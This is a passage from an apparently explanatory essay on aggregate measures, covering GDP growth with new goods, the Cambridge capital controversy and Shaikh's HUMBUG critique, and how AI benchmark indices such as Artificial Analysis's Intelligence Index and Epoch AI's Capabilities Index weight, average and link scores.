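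All the usual correlations still hold in this world. Countries that can afford more of the available goods have higher GDP and live better. If bad weather cuts the output of everything by 10% every other year, the bad years have lower GDP. Over the long run, both GDP and prosperity rise. A statistician there could collect centuries of data showing that GDP tracks prosperity, and would still be wrong to prefer the future with faster GDP growth.

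The logic seems right, but the size of the problem depends on assumptions about technology and tastes. The argument assumes that people become nearly satiated with the goods they have and move their spending to new goods whose quantities grow more slowly. Trammell concedes that many recent goods have grown faster than older ones. Semiconductors, for example, have grown much faster than musical performances. He offers two reasons why variety might slow growth anyway. A fixed number of researchers must spread their effort over more goods, and firms that learn by producing may learn slowly while a product is expensive and rare. Both reasons are plausible, but neither shows that new goods grow more slowly on average.

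He also thinks that GDP correlates only weakly with prosperity across realistic futures, at least over twenty years or more. Calculating that correlation requires knowing how likely each path of technology is, which he says he won't try to specify. His examples show that GDP could mislead us, but the weakness of the correlation is his judgement, and someone who expects most new goods to resemble semiconductors could reasonably disagree.

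A defender of GDP has a better reply, which is that the weights are correct. When people have more food than they can use, another 5% is worth little to them. Over a short period, share-weighted growth correctly measures the value of new output at current prices relative to what people already spend, even if preferences aren't homothetic. Keeping old prices would be worse, and Trammell rejects that too. If someone turned the oceans into orange juice, GDP at fixed prices would rise enormously, although people would only have gained a lot of free orange juice.

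We could also compare two futures by what people would consume in each, as economists do with two countries, instead of by their growth rates. In the example, both futures have the same amount of food but the second also has string quartets, so any sensible index would put it ahead. It is harder to say how far ahead, because if people can get only so much satisfaction from food, there may be no amount of it that would make up for losing the music. But the index would still put the two futures in the right order, which the chained growth rates fail to do.

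This makes the comparison meaningful only for someone who can describe what people would consume in both futures, which forecasters usually can't. A growth rate is attractive partly because it seems to make such a description unnecessary. Trammell's own forecast for a fully automated economy shows how wide the range of possible growth rates is without one. If robots could make everything, including more robots, and preferences were homothetic, output could grow about as fast as robots multiply. Octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year, so he takes growth six or seven orders of magnitude above today's as a natural central case. But robots could also introduce new goods that grow slowly. His middle 50% range for peak growth in such an economy runs from ten times today's rate to a trillion times. Allowing for the chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches or human company,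 holds growth back, he thinks there is about an even chance that growth never exceeds ten times its current rate.

This hardly matters for most of what governments do with GDP. A finance ministry that forecasts next year's tax revenue is comparing two years with almost the same goods, and it has decades of similar forecasts to learn from. Someone who uses GDP growth to judge how far AI will transform life by 2046 has no such record. The same caution applies to any aggregate, because success in one kind of comparison may not carry over to another. We can't test whether faster GDP growth identifies the better of two technological futures, because we would need to observe several and can observe only one.

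## Can an aggregate predict well and still measure nothing?

An aggregate with a long record of success may still measure nothing if the calculation would have given a good result with almost any data. Economists have argued for decades about whether this is true of measures of total capital (the machines, buildings and stocks of goods that firms use in production).

Economists often write a country's output as an aggregate production function, Q = f(K, L), where K is the amount of capital and L is hours of labour. This equation supports a simple theory of who earns what. Each extra unit of capital adds less to output than the one before, so a country with more capital should have a lower return on it and a lower interest rate. In the 1950s Joan Robinson complained that teachers hurry students past the equation in the hope that they will "forget to ask in what units K is measured". Cohen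 and Harcourt (2003), in *Whatever Happened to the Cambridge Capital Theory Controversies?*, recount the dispute that followed between Robinson and her colleague Piero Sraffa at Cambridge University in England and Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow at MIT in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

### Adding looms to lorries

A loom and a lorry have no useful physical unit in common, so economists add up their values in money. A machine's value is either what it cost to make or what its future output is worth today, and both depend on the interest rate. A machine that will earn $100 a year for ten years is worth $772 today at 5% interest and $614 at 10%. Cost also depends on the interest rate because firms pay for labour and materials long before the machine is finished.

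GDP also uses prices as weights. But the theory of capital uses total capital, K, to explain the interest rate, which is one of the prices used to calculate K. Sraffa asked what good such a quantity was for "its traditional purpose".

One can resolve this circularity by solving for the interest rate and the value of capital together. But the solution may contradict the theory's main prediction, that more capital goes with a lower interest rate.

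### Two ways to make champagne

Samuelson (1966), in *A Summing Up*, showed this with two techniques for making champagne from labour, time and free grapes. Technique A takes 7 units of labour two periods before the champagne is ready. Technique B takes 2 units three periods before and 6 units one period before. If a unit of labour costs $1 and the interest rate per period is r, then

cost of A = 7(1 + r)²

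cost of B = 2(1 + r)³ + 6(1 + r).

The two costs are equal when 1 + r is 1.5 or 2, that is, at interest rates of 50% and 100%.

| Interest rate | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cheaper technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $7.00 | $8.00 | A |
| 50% | $15.75 | $15.75 | equal |
| 75% | $21.44 | $21.22 | B |
| 100% | $28.00 | $28.00 | equal |
| 125% | $35.44 | $36.28 | A |

Without interest, A is cheaper because it needs less labour. At middling rates B is cheaper because most of its work comes late, so little interest builds up on it. At very high rates, compound interest on B's two early units outweighs that advantage. (The rates look absurd, but if a period lasts ten years, 50% and 100% are only about 4.1% and 7.2% a year.)

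Economists call the return to A reswitching. It means that no fixed ranking of the techniques by amount of capital can fit the theory, which predicts that producers will choose the technique that uses more capital at low interest rates and the other at high ones. If A uses more capital, the return to A above 100% contradicts this prediction, and if B uses more, the choice of A at the lowest rates does.

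Measuring capital by value doesn't help, because the value of the same physical goods can change with the interest rate, and whether it rises or falls can depend on the unit. A producer who finishes one unit of champagne every period with technique A always has two batches under way. One has just begun and is worth $7, and the other is a period old and worth $7(1 + r), where r is the interest rate. Together they are worth $14 when r is zero and $22.75 when it is 125%. If we measure their value in champagne instead of dollars, it falls from 2 units to 0.64.

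At an interest rate of 100%, the capital in A is worth $21, or $3.00 per unit of labour, and the capital in B is worth $20, or $2.50 per unit. So when the rate drops from just above 100% to just below, producers switch to B and use less capital per unit of labour, although the theory predicts that they will use more.

Samuelson conceded that, once an economy has more than one good, such results may be usual and the simple theory "cannot be universally valid". His example doesn't show how often they occur in real economies, and economists still dispute this. Sraffa's side thought how often they occur didn't matter, because a theory that needs an exact quantity of capital fails if no such quantity exists.

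### When machines do add up

In 1947, Wassily Leontief worked out the basic condition for combining different things into a single total. Suppose a bakery has ovens and vans. We can combine them into one amount of capital only if the number of vans that would make up for losing an oven doesn't depend on how many people work there. If it takes one van when the bakery has few workers and three when it has many, any single figure for its equipment will be wrong in one of the two cases.

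Franklin Fisher of MIT (not Irving Fisher of the ideal index formula) worked out when one can add up capital across firms, assuming constant returns to scale and workers who go wherever they produce most. A new machine can count as two old ones only if it produces as much as two old ones with any given number of workers. A machine that does the work of two with half the operators breaks this rule, and firms often buy such machines.

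Fisher called the conditions for an aggregate production function "far too stringent to be believable". *Aggregation in Production Functions*, a survey by Felipe and Fisher (2003), describes the aggregation problems as insurmountable. In 1962 Samuelson tried to build an aggregate from different kinds of machines, but he assumed that every industry used capital and labour in the same proportions, which he later realised amounted to assuming a single good.

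### Data that spell HUMBUG

Defenders of the aggregate production function could still point out that it fitted the data. Solow's famous 1957 paper used the Cobb-Douglas form,

Q = A K^β L^(1−β),

where A is the level of technology. He estimated how much technology had improved, removed that from the growth of American output per worker, and compared what remained with capital per worker. For 1909–42 the curve explained more than 99.9% of the variation. The exponent β came out at 0.353, almost exactly the share of profits in income, which is what the theory predicts if capital earns what it contributes.

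Shaikh, in *Laws of production and laws of algebra*, an expanded version of a 1974 note, shows that Solow could hardly have found anything else. The argument takes four steps:

1. Output per worker, q, goes either to wages or to profits. So q = w + rk, where w is the wage, k is capital per worker and r is now the rate of profit, meaning profits divided by capital. This is true by definition. It holds for any numbers at all in the capital column, because r adjusts to fit them.
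2. If s is the share of profits and g stands for a growth rate, it follows that g(q) = (1 − s)g(w) + s g(r) + s g(k).
3. Solow measured technical progress as g(q) − s g(k). By step 2, this is just an average of the growth rates of wages and the profit rate, weighted by their shares.
4. If s is constant, adding up the growth rates over time gives q = cBkˢ, where c is a constant and B is the accumulated "technical progress" from step 3. Dividing q by B must then leave ckˢ, a perfect Cobb-Douglas curve with the profit share as its exponent.

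The profit share in the American data was roughly constant at 0.35, so Solow's curve reproduced a number he had put in.

Shaikh invented an economy whose data points spell HUMBUG on a graph of output against capital per worker. He gave it the profit shares from Solow's data and applied Solow's method. The fitted curve explained 99.3% of the variation, and its exponent of 0.34 equaled the average profit share.

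Fisher had reached a similar conclusion in 1971 by simulating economies. Each industry had its own kind of machine and its own production function, and Fisher deliberately violated the conditions for adding the machines up. He ran 1,010 simulations of 20 years each. Whenever the share of wages happened to stay roughly constant, an aggregate Cobb-Douglas function fitted the data and explained wages well, although no true aggregate existed. Fisher concluded that the function fitted because the wage share was constant, whereas economists had thought the production function made the share constant. Decades later, in his endorsement of a book by Felipe and McCombie, he called such fits to money values a tautology.

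### Solow's reply

Solow (1974), in *Law of Production and Laws of Algebra*, answered Shaikh that his own method was always meant to produce an exact Cobb-Douglas curve and put everything else into the technology term, so the close fit was never supposed to be a test. Shaikh finds this hard to reconcile with Solow's 1957 paper, where he remarked on how tight the fit was.

Solow's second point is better. He fitted the HUMBUG data again, but assumed that technology changed at a steady rate instead of attributing whatever was left over to it. The fit was very poor, and the coefficient on capital was negative, which would mean that adding machines reduced output. He argued that real data do not produce such results.

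Shaikh replied that nothing in economic theory requires technology to improve steadily. After smoothing the data, he fitted his own curve to the HUMBUG technology term, and it explained 82% of the variation. But the curve had 16 parameters for 38 data points, and correcting for this reduces the figure to 68%. The fit is a weak answer to Solow, because a curve with that many parameters can fit almost anything.

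Still, passing Solow's test doesn't establish that an aggregate exists. The test distinguishes the American economy from nonsense, but Fisher's simulated economies weren't nonsense either. In his runs with technical progress, the equation that worked best also included a steady trend. An economy with a constant profit share and smoothly growing wages can pass the test without having an aggregate production function.

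### Fictions that economists keep using

Solow never claimed that an exact quantity of capital existed. He recognised in the 1950s that the measurement problem could be solved only in very special cases, and he used a single figure for capital, K, to get rough magnitudes, as if a simple model had produced the data. The historian of economics Mark Blaug thought the critics' demand for exactness was crazy, and compared them to people who learn that a car needs five tyres instead of four and conclude that they must switch to an aeroplane.

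This defence is reasonable but limited, and most economists accepted it. In *The Microeconomic Foundations of Aggregate Production Functions*, Baqaee and Farhi (2018) judge that the English side won the argument but arguably failed to change economists' practice, because it offered no convenient replacement for the aggregate function. They try to supply one with a method that keeps as many kinds of capital and labour separate as necessary. It uses the technology of individual producers and their trade with one another to work out how total output responds to each kind. For example, it shows how easily the economy as a whole can substitute one kind of labour for another, which economists had usually assumed or estimated directly.

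Baqaee and Farhi's approach doesn't need a single measure of capital, and it can reproduce the reswitching examples, so it doesn't depend on ruling them out. But it still needs a price index to get a single measure of output, and for this they make the usual assumption that final demand is homothetic. They also assume an economy without distortions.

### A result that could have come out differently

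An aggregate that measures nothing can still predict well. Suppose an economy of Fisher's kind has two industries of equal size, and wages take 60% of output in one and 90% in the other. Wages are then 75% of total output, and an aggregate function fitted to past data will predict them well as long as the mix of industries stays the same. If the first industry grows to three-quarters of output, wages fall to 67.5% of the total, but the function still predicts 75%. Its earlier predictions were accurate because the mix was stable, and the function doesn't describe that mix.

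So a good fit is evidence for an aggregate only if the fit would have been unlikely without one. Shaikh and Fisher checked this by applying the same method to data in which the aggregate is known not to exist. Solow's original curve fails the check because it also fits the HUMBUG data. A smooth trend in an AI capability score needs the same check, since the method might produce one even if the benchmarks reflected no common ability.

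This mistake is easy to make. *Humbug Labor Values* (Sabatino, 2026) argues that Shaikh, who had written about it, made it himself in his later work on the labour theory of value, which relates prices to the labour that goods require. Shaikh found a high correlation between labour values and the sales of American industries, but according to Sabatino, his method rearranges accounting identities in a way that produces a high correlation anyway.

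The useful tests are predictions that the accounting doesn't guarantee. If K measures something that determines the return on capital, countries with more capital per worker should have lower returns, other things being equal. Robinson pointed out that American industry generally had the most capital per worker, yet nobody had suggested that its rate of profit was exceptionally low. Cohen and Harcourt report that later comparisons between countries also did not show the predicted pattern.

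A defender can reply that the United States also has better technology, which keeps its returns high. This may well be true, but the defender needs evidence of better technology that doesn't come from the same equation. Otherwise the technology term can account for any failed prediction, just as it accounted for the data that spelled HUMBUG.

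## What takes the place of prices when AI benchmarks are combined?

Economists who measure capital can at least add up the cost of different machines, such as looms and lorries. AI benchmark scores have no prices, so an index that combines them needs another source of weights.

Suppose bread costs $4 a loaf and coffee $8 a bag. A household that buys both will shift its spending until one more bag of coffee is worth about as much to it as two more loaves. A household of coffee lovers might drink ten times as much, but it will end up at the same trade-off because it pays the same prices. The price ratio therefore describes the trade-off at the margin for everyone who buys both goods, whatever their tastes. Rich households still count for more than poor ones, because the weights depend on how much money is spent.

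People pay for AI models, but they buy coding, physics and office skills in one package, so the price doesn't directly show how many points on a coding benchmark they would give up for a point on a physics benchmark.

### A price list nobody wrote

The simplest substitute for prices is an unweighted average, which treats a percentage point as equally valuable on every test. If an index averages one test each of coding, maths and law, coding counts for a third. Adding a second coding test raises that to half, even if nobody thinks coding has become more important.

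Artificial Analysis avoids this by setting a weight for each category and then dividing that weight among the category's tests. But its editors still have to choose the categories. In January 2026 they gave four categories 25% each, and in June they raised agentic tasks (in which a model carries out a job in many steps) to 34%. In October they returned to four equal categories, with partly different contents. Some weights also depend on how much the editors trust a test. In September, they doubled the weight of private tests to 40% to make it harder for AI developers to game the index.

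An editor's weights imply specific trade-offs between tests. For some of the tests in version 5 of the Intelligence Index, the table shows how much a model's score on that test alone must rise to add one point to its overall score.

| Test | Weight | Improvement worth one index point |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase (office projects) | 15% | 133 rating points |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to real software) | 15% | about 9 of 132 tasks |
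| Terminal-Bench-Science (research work) | 15% | about 5 of 70 tasks |
| CritPt v2, hard subset (research physics) | 10% | 4 of 40 questions |
| HLE-Diamond (expert questions) | 10% | 100 of 1,000 questions |
| GDP.pdf (long documents) | 5% | 20 of 100 tasks |

One physics question counts as much as 25 expert questions or five document tasks. These rates follow from the weights and the number of questions in each test, and Artificial Analysis doesn't argue for them.

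The rate for AA-Briefcase also depends on how Artificial Analysis converts its results to a scale from 0 to 1. The results are Elo ratings, which come from comparing models' work in pairs and have no fixed maximum. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from each rating and divides by 2,000. If it divided by 1,000 instead, each rating point would count twice as much, although the official weight would still be 15%.

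Tests with the same official weight can also affect the results very differently. When version 5 came out, Artificial Analysis gave Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 32. Opus led by 18 percentage points on FrontierCode and by 46 on Terminal-Bench-Science. Both tests have a weight of 15%, so FrontierCode accounts for 2.7 points of the 26-point gap and Terminal-Bench-Science for 6.9.

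### Time, pay and popularity

Artificial Analysis also publishes indexes for six fields of work, with weights based on how often each capability appears in the field's real tasks. It uses a classification of work activities in the style of O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. For example, tool use in business apps has a weight of 35% in strategy and operations, 15% in healthcare and 5% in law.

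Someone could check these weights by watching people work, which is an advantage. But how often people do a task doesn't show how valuable it is, since a lawyer may spend hours on email and ten minutes on the clause that decides a case. The tests also only approximate the real work. For example, the healthcare index gives tool use a weight of 15% and measures it with a benchmark whose tasks cover finance, HR, marketing, operations, sales and support.

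Pay is closer to the prices used in GDP. OpenAI's GDPval (2025) covers 44 occupations, which OpenAI chose from the largest sectors of the US economy based on their workers' total pay. But its main score counts every task equally, so pay determines which occupations are included, not how much weight they get. The Remote Labor Index uses real projects from freelancing platforms and, according to Epoch AI, has people compare the AI's work with a human's. Each project has a price, so one can add up what a model would have earned. By that measure, ten $50 logos count as much as one $500 animation.

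Valuing AI's work at what people charge for it works fairly well while AI does little of the work. But those are the prices people charge when only people can do the job. If a model makes a million logos overnight, valuing them at $50 each gives $50 million, although nobody would buy that many at that price. Valuing the computers of 1998 at 1970 prices overstated their worth in the same way. Human pay is a better guide to how much paid work AI could take over than to what AI's output is worth.

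Researchers' attention is another possible source of weights. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) builds an index modelled on stock-market indices such as the S&P 500. It covers 8,858 combinations of a task and a dataset, including many Atari games, and gives more weight to those with more contributions. These weights reflect researchers' choices about where to put their effort, but researchers may choose a test because it is convenient. The index also rises when new tests appear, so its doubling time of around 2.5 to 3 years partly reflects how fast people write tests.

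Epoch AI uses a statistical model to set the weights, giving more weight to the benchmarks that are most informative about general capability. The statistical model estimates how hard each benchmark is from the results of AI models that were tested on several. People still choose which benchmarks to include, but they don't have to decide how many physics questions a coding task is worth.

A test can be good at separating models without measuring anything important. A price index built on this principle might give rents little weight because they don't move closely with other prices, even though people spend a large part of their income on rent. Epoch AI accepts that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field. Epoch includes GDPval and the Remote Labor Index among its benchmarks, but it doesn't give tests extra weight for measuring paid work.

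### Two models and three averages

Even with agreed weights, one still has to choose how to average the scores. Suppose model X scores 10 on one test and 40 on another, while model Y scores 20 on both. Relative to X, Y scores 2 on the first test and 0.5 on the second, which averages 1.25, so Y comes out 25% better. Relative to Y, X scores 0.5 and 2, so X comes out 25% better. The geometric mean of 2 and 0.5 is 1, so with that average the models are equal whichever one is the reference.

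Computer engineers had this problem in the 1980s, when they rated machines by their speed relative to a reference machine. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How Not to Lie with Statistics*, showed that the ranking of machines can depend on the choice of reference if these ratios are combined with an ordinary average, but not if they are combined with a geometric mean. The geometric mean of the ratios is a Jevons index with programs in place of goods. SPEC, whose chip scores Byrne and colleagues later used to measure quality, adopted it for its first suite of tests in 1989.

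The geometric mean also limits the effect of one extreme result. SPEC's first suite had ten programs, and one, matrix300, spent nearly all its time on a single line of code. An improved compiler (the software that translates a program for the machine) made matrix300 run about nine times as fast on one IBM computer. If all ten ratios had started equal, that speedup would have raised their ordinary average by 80% but their geometric mean by only 25%. SPEC dropped matrix300 from its next suite.

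Smith (1988) objected in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number* that users want to know how long their work will take. If the scores of X and Y are running times in seconds, X needs 50 seconds in total to run both programs and Y needs 40, so Y finishes 20% sooner even though their geometric means are equal. Fleming and Wallace themselves recommended adding up the raw results whenever the total is meaningful.

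A total of AI scores is meaningful if every question is equally worth answering. If each test has 100 questions, X answers 50 correctly and Y answers 40, so X is ahead. Artificial Analysis takes ordinary averages of scores on fixed scales, so it needs no reference model. Geometric means would be awkward because going from 1% to 2% on one test would count as much as going from 40% to 80% on another, and a zero on any test would make the whole score zero.

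### Fifty cents for a year of life

Development economists have long studied indices that don't use prices. In *Mashup Indices of Development*, Ravallion (2012) calls an index a "mashup" when its maker can choose the components and weights almost freely, because neither theory nor practice offers much guidance. He contrasts this with GDP, where economic theory gives reasons to use prices. Most AI indices are mashups in this sense.

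Ravallion's main example is the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, schooling and income. In 2010 the UN switched from an ordinary average of the three to a geometric mean, so that a country could no longer fully make up for poor health with high income. In *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012), he calculated the value of a longer life implied by the new formula.

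In the 2010 version, the health component is proportional to life expectancy minus 20 years, and the income component to the logarithm of income per person divided by $163. If income per person is y and life expectancy is L, a small increase in life expectancy raises the index as much as extra income at a rate, in dollars per year of life, of

y × ln(y / 163) / (L − 20).

The UN's formula valued a year of life at about 50 cents in Zimbabwe, where income was $176 and life expectancy was 47, and at nearly $9,000 in Qatar, where income was about $79,000 and life expectancy was 76. The UN chose the formula for sensible reasons and surely didn't intend to value a year of life some 17,000 times as highly in Qatar, but that trade-off followed from the algebra.

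Ravallion asked for such trade-offs to be explicit. To its credit, Artificial Analysis publishes enough detail for anyone to work them out. It also says it is confident that its index is more useful for comparing language models than any other metric. That may be true for some users, but not for someone who wants a model to read long contracts and doesn't care about physics.

### Tests as voters

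One could avoid comparing points on different tests by using only each test's ranking of the models. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat this as an election in which the tests vote and the models are the candidates. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining ranked votes can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions when there are three or more candidates. One condition is that the order of two candidates shouldn't depend on a third.

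Average ranks break this condition because adding a model can reverse the order of two others. Suppose A beats B on three tests and B beats A on two, so A has the better average rank, 1.4 to 1.6. A third model, C, is then added, and it comes last on the first three tests and between B and A on the other two. A's average rank becomes 1.8 while B's stays at 1.6, so B is now ahead, although C is worse than B on every test and neither A's nor B's scores have changed.

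Averaging scores avoids this problem, but it makes the ranking depend on how widely the models' scores vary on each test. Zhang and Hardt studied seven benchmarks that combine scores and eleven that combine ranks. The more the order of the models varied from task to task within a benchmark, the more easily irrelevant changes altered the overall ranking. A benchmark maker can get a stable ranking by choosing tasks that order the models similarly, but the extra tasks then add little information.

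Some of the disagreement between benchmarks may come from how companies prepare their models. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) gave 61 models the same training for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them. The rankings then agreed much more closely, and one underlying factor accounted for nearly all the differences in scores. This suggests that models' potential is more one-dimensional than their ordinary scores. But someone who uses a model without retraining it gets the strengths and weaknesses it already has.

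### When weights stop mattering

Weights would matter little if all scores rose and fell together. In economics this is the composite commodity theorem, which Leontief published in 1936 and Hicks in 1939. If the prices of several goods always change in the same proportion, economists can treat them as a single good. When bread and phones both become 10% more expensive, their average price rises 10% whatever the weights. If one model scores twice as high as another on every test, its average is also twice as high whatever the weights.

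Benchmark scores tend to move together. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, and Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) found in *Observational Scaling Laws* that a single dimension captured about 80% of the variation across a set of standard benchmarks. Epoch AI suggests that there may be an underlying general ability, somewhat like IQ, or that companies may work on many areas separately and improve them all for each release. If the second explanation is right, the correlation could weaken as soon as companies specialise.

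The correlation is also partly due to the wide range of models in the data. Almost any test will show that a large new model is better than a small old one, just as GDP per person shows that Americans live better than Malawians. The leading models are much closer together, so the choice of test matters more when comparing them. In October, Artificial Analysis reported that six models each led at least one of its nine tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of computer tasks such as programming, but scored only 34% on Terminal-Bench-Science, where the leader scored 63%.

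The theorem requires scores to move in proportion, and a high correlation doesn't guarantee that. Suppose three successive models score 10, 30 and 40 on one test and 10, 20 and 40 on another. The tests rank the models identically, but progress slows down on the first and speeds up on the second, while their equally weighted average rises steadily. So even if all tests ranked models in the same order, that wouldn't settle whether AI progress is accelerating.

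Lewbel (1996) showed that the goods' prices needn't move in exact proportion, as long as changes in their relative prices are unrelated to the group's general price level. Benchmarks are unlikely to meet this weaker condition either. As models improve, scores on easy tests stop rising while scores on hard ones start to rise quickly, so relative scores depend directly on the general level. *The Price of Intelligence* illustrates how this can affect an index. Dropping the benchmarks it had flagged for contamination (test questions may have leaked into training data) barely changed the ranking of models, with a correlation of 0.998, but changed the measured price trend by 0.49 log points a year.

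A second dimension can show differences between models that a single score leaves out. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) found that, after general capability, models differed most in how closely they fit a pattern typical of Anthropic's Claude models, which were relatively good at agentic tasks and relatively weak at vision and maths. Moving weight in an index from maths to agentic tasks will therefore tend to favour models like Claude, whatever the reason for the change.

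The need for a second dimension is even clearer when people are scored on the same scale as AI models. Most people find the visual puzzles in the ARC-AGI benchmark easy but do little better than chance on the graduate-level science questions in GPQA. Many AI models have shown the opposite pattern. If higher ability means higher scores on both tests, a single ability score can't account for these results, because it would have to rank people both above and below the same models.

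### Changing the version

Artificial Analysis handles small and large changes to its index differently. In August, it replaced the AI models that grade some of its tests and updated all its published results (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Most models' scores changed by less than a point, and the largest rise was 2.7 points. A change like this leaves old and new models comparable.

Version 5 of Artificial Analysis's index replaced much of its basket of benchmarks, and many older models didn't get new scores. Raschka (2026), who keeps a gallery of model designs, found that only 15 of the 87 models with pages at Artificial Analysis had a version 5 score on 2 November. He now records version 5 scores separately from the earlier version's. Globaia, which charts AI progress since 2023, switched to Epoch AI's index because it could no longer chart the whole period with version 5.

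A price statistician would try to link the versions through models that have scores on both, but the number of new points that equal one old point varies by model. Artificial Analysis reports that the gap between GPT-6.1 Sol's scores at its lowest and highest effort settings was 10 points on the old version and 20 on the new one, while the same gap for Claude Sonnet 5.5 grew from 20 points to 29. An old point is therefore worth 2 new points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.45 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. One can still link the two series, but the result will depend on which models are used.

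Scores from the two versions therefore aren't directly comparable, and a change between them doesn't show progress or decline. When the version changed, the gap between the leader and the best open-weights model (one that people can download) grew from 3 points to 12, but this doesn't mean that open models suddenly fell behind. The comparison counts Kimi K3.1 Pro as an open-weights model, although its developer had not yet released it for download. On its trends page, Artificial Analysis plots progress over time with its separate Progress Index and uses the Intelligence Index to compare each company's best model.

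## How are AI benchmarks stitched together over time?

When Epoch AI adds a model or a benchmark to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), it recalculates every score from all the results together, so the index has no separate versions to convert between. The method, called item response theory, comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who took different exams.

### One curve for every test

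The method describes each AI model by one number, its capability, and each benchmark by two, its difficulty and its slope. Together they give the score that a model should get:

expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x).

The function σ turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%, along an S-shaped curve. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how sharply the score rises around that point.

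Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale. WeirdML, a coding test, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

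Nobody knows these numbers in advance, so a computer estimates them all at once by looking for the values that bring the expected scores closest to the actual ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated 253 numbers this way from 1,324 scores, which covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks but only about a fifth of the possible pairings. The method doesn't use a model's release date or the computing power that went into it, so nothing in the formula forces newer models to score higher.

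The scores determine only relative positions. Expected scores would stay the same if we added 10 to every capability and difficulty, or if we doubled all those numbers and halved the slopes, so two values have to be set by convention. The paper gave WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The ECI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On the paper's scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81 and GPT-5 at its highest setting scores 2.65, so one unit on that scale equals roughly 24 ECI points.

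### A link worked by hand

Suppose an old test has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Model A took only this test and scored 50%. Model B scored 90% on the old test and 20% on a new one. Model C took only the new test and scored 60%. How far ahead of A is C?

Turning the formula around gives a model's distance from a test's difficulty:

capability − difficulty = ln(score / (1 − score)) / slope.

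If the new test also has a slope of 1, the link takes three steps:

1. On the old test, A's 50% puts it at 0, and B's 90% puts it at ln(9) = 2.20.
2. On the new test, B's 20% means that B is 1.39 below the test's difficulty, which must therefore be 3.58.
3. C's 60% puts it 0.41 above that difficulty, at 3.99.

So C leads B by 1.79 units and A by 3.99, although A and C have no test in common. But if the new test has a slope of 2, all distances on it are half as large, so its difficulty is 2.89 and C leads B by 0.90.

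Both slopes fit the four scores perfectly, so we need another model that took both tests to choose between them. A model that scored 95% on the old test should score 35% on the new one if the slope is 1, and 53% if the slope is 2. We can only use this difference to choose a slope if we know that the model was better than B on the old test. If that test has 100 questions, 95% is only five more correct answers than B's 90%, and chance typically moves a score of 90% by about three points. The models that connect an old test to a new one tend to be near the top of the first and near the bottom of the second. The S-curve is almost flat at both ends, so a small error in the score becomes a large error in distance.

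Contamination can cause such an error. Suppose some of the old test's questions leaked into B's training data, so that B scored 95% instead of 90%. That moves B up by 0.75. If the new test's slope is 1, the error also moves the new test's difficulty and model C up by 0.75. C's lead over B is still 1.79, but its lead over A is now 4.74 instead of 3.99, even though none of the leaked questions were in C's training data. On the paper's scale, where WinoGrande has the same difficulty and slope as the old test here, the best models improve by 0.55 units a year, so the error would look like 16 months of progress.

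With many linking models, one contaminated result distorts the estimate much less, because the other results offset it. Using many models doesn't help if the same questions leaked to all of them.

### What the founding paper checked

According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, Google DeepMind, whose models the index rates, funded the paper and supplied two of its five authors, but the index belongs to Epoch. Choosing a different benchmark to fix the scale made little difference to the paper's results. Across 100 trials that dropped benchmarks at random, the median growth rate was 0.54 units a year, with 95% of the results between 0.43 and 0.64. The trend evidently depends less on one or two benchmarks than on the starting date, since including the sparse data from before 2023 lowers the growth rate to 0.42.

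To look for signs that AI companies train for particular tests, the paper compared capabilities estimated from benchmarks the companies report with those estimated from benchmarks they don't. Estimates from the reported benchmarks were 0.12 units higher, which is less than three months of progress and not statistically significant. This is reassuring, but the evidence is weak because one group had only nine benchmarks and the other ten.

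A more demanding check compared the capability scores with a measurement that was not used to calculate them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The capability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, against a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to the benchmark scores used in the calculation, because the result could easily have been worse. However, both measures rise with almost every new generation of models, and two series that rise over time will correlate even if they have little else in common.

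The method detected simulated speed-ups quickly, but it also reported a speed-up 38% of the time on average when simulated progress was perfectly steady. These simulations all gave each model a single underlying capability, so they can't show how the method would behave if models had no such capability. Testing that would require simulating models whose coding and maths skills improve independently and checking whether the index still rises smoothly, much as Shaikh tested Solow's method on data that spelled HUMBUG when plotted.

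Stitching doesn't entirely remove the need to choose weights either. The fit treats each benchmark as one item, however many questions it has, so splitting a benchmark into two similar halves gives it almost double the influence. This matters because Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* currently lists several families of related tests, such as two levels of FrontierMath and two generations of ARC-AGI.

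### The current index

The ECI now covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. Before fitting, Epoch rescales the scores so that random guessing counts as 0% and the best achievable result as 100%. For example, 43% of the easier problems in the first version of FrontierMath had errors, so a model could legitimately score at most 57% on them, and a raw score of 40% now counts as 70%. For a model tested at several settings, Epoch uses only the best score on each benchmark.

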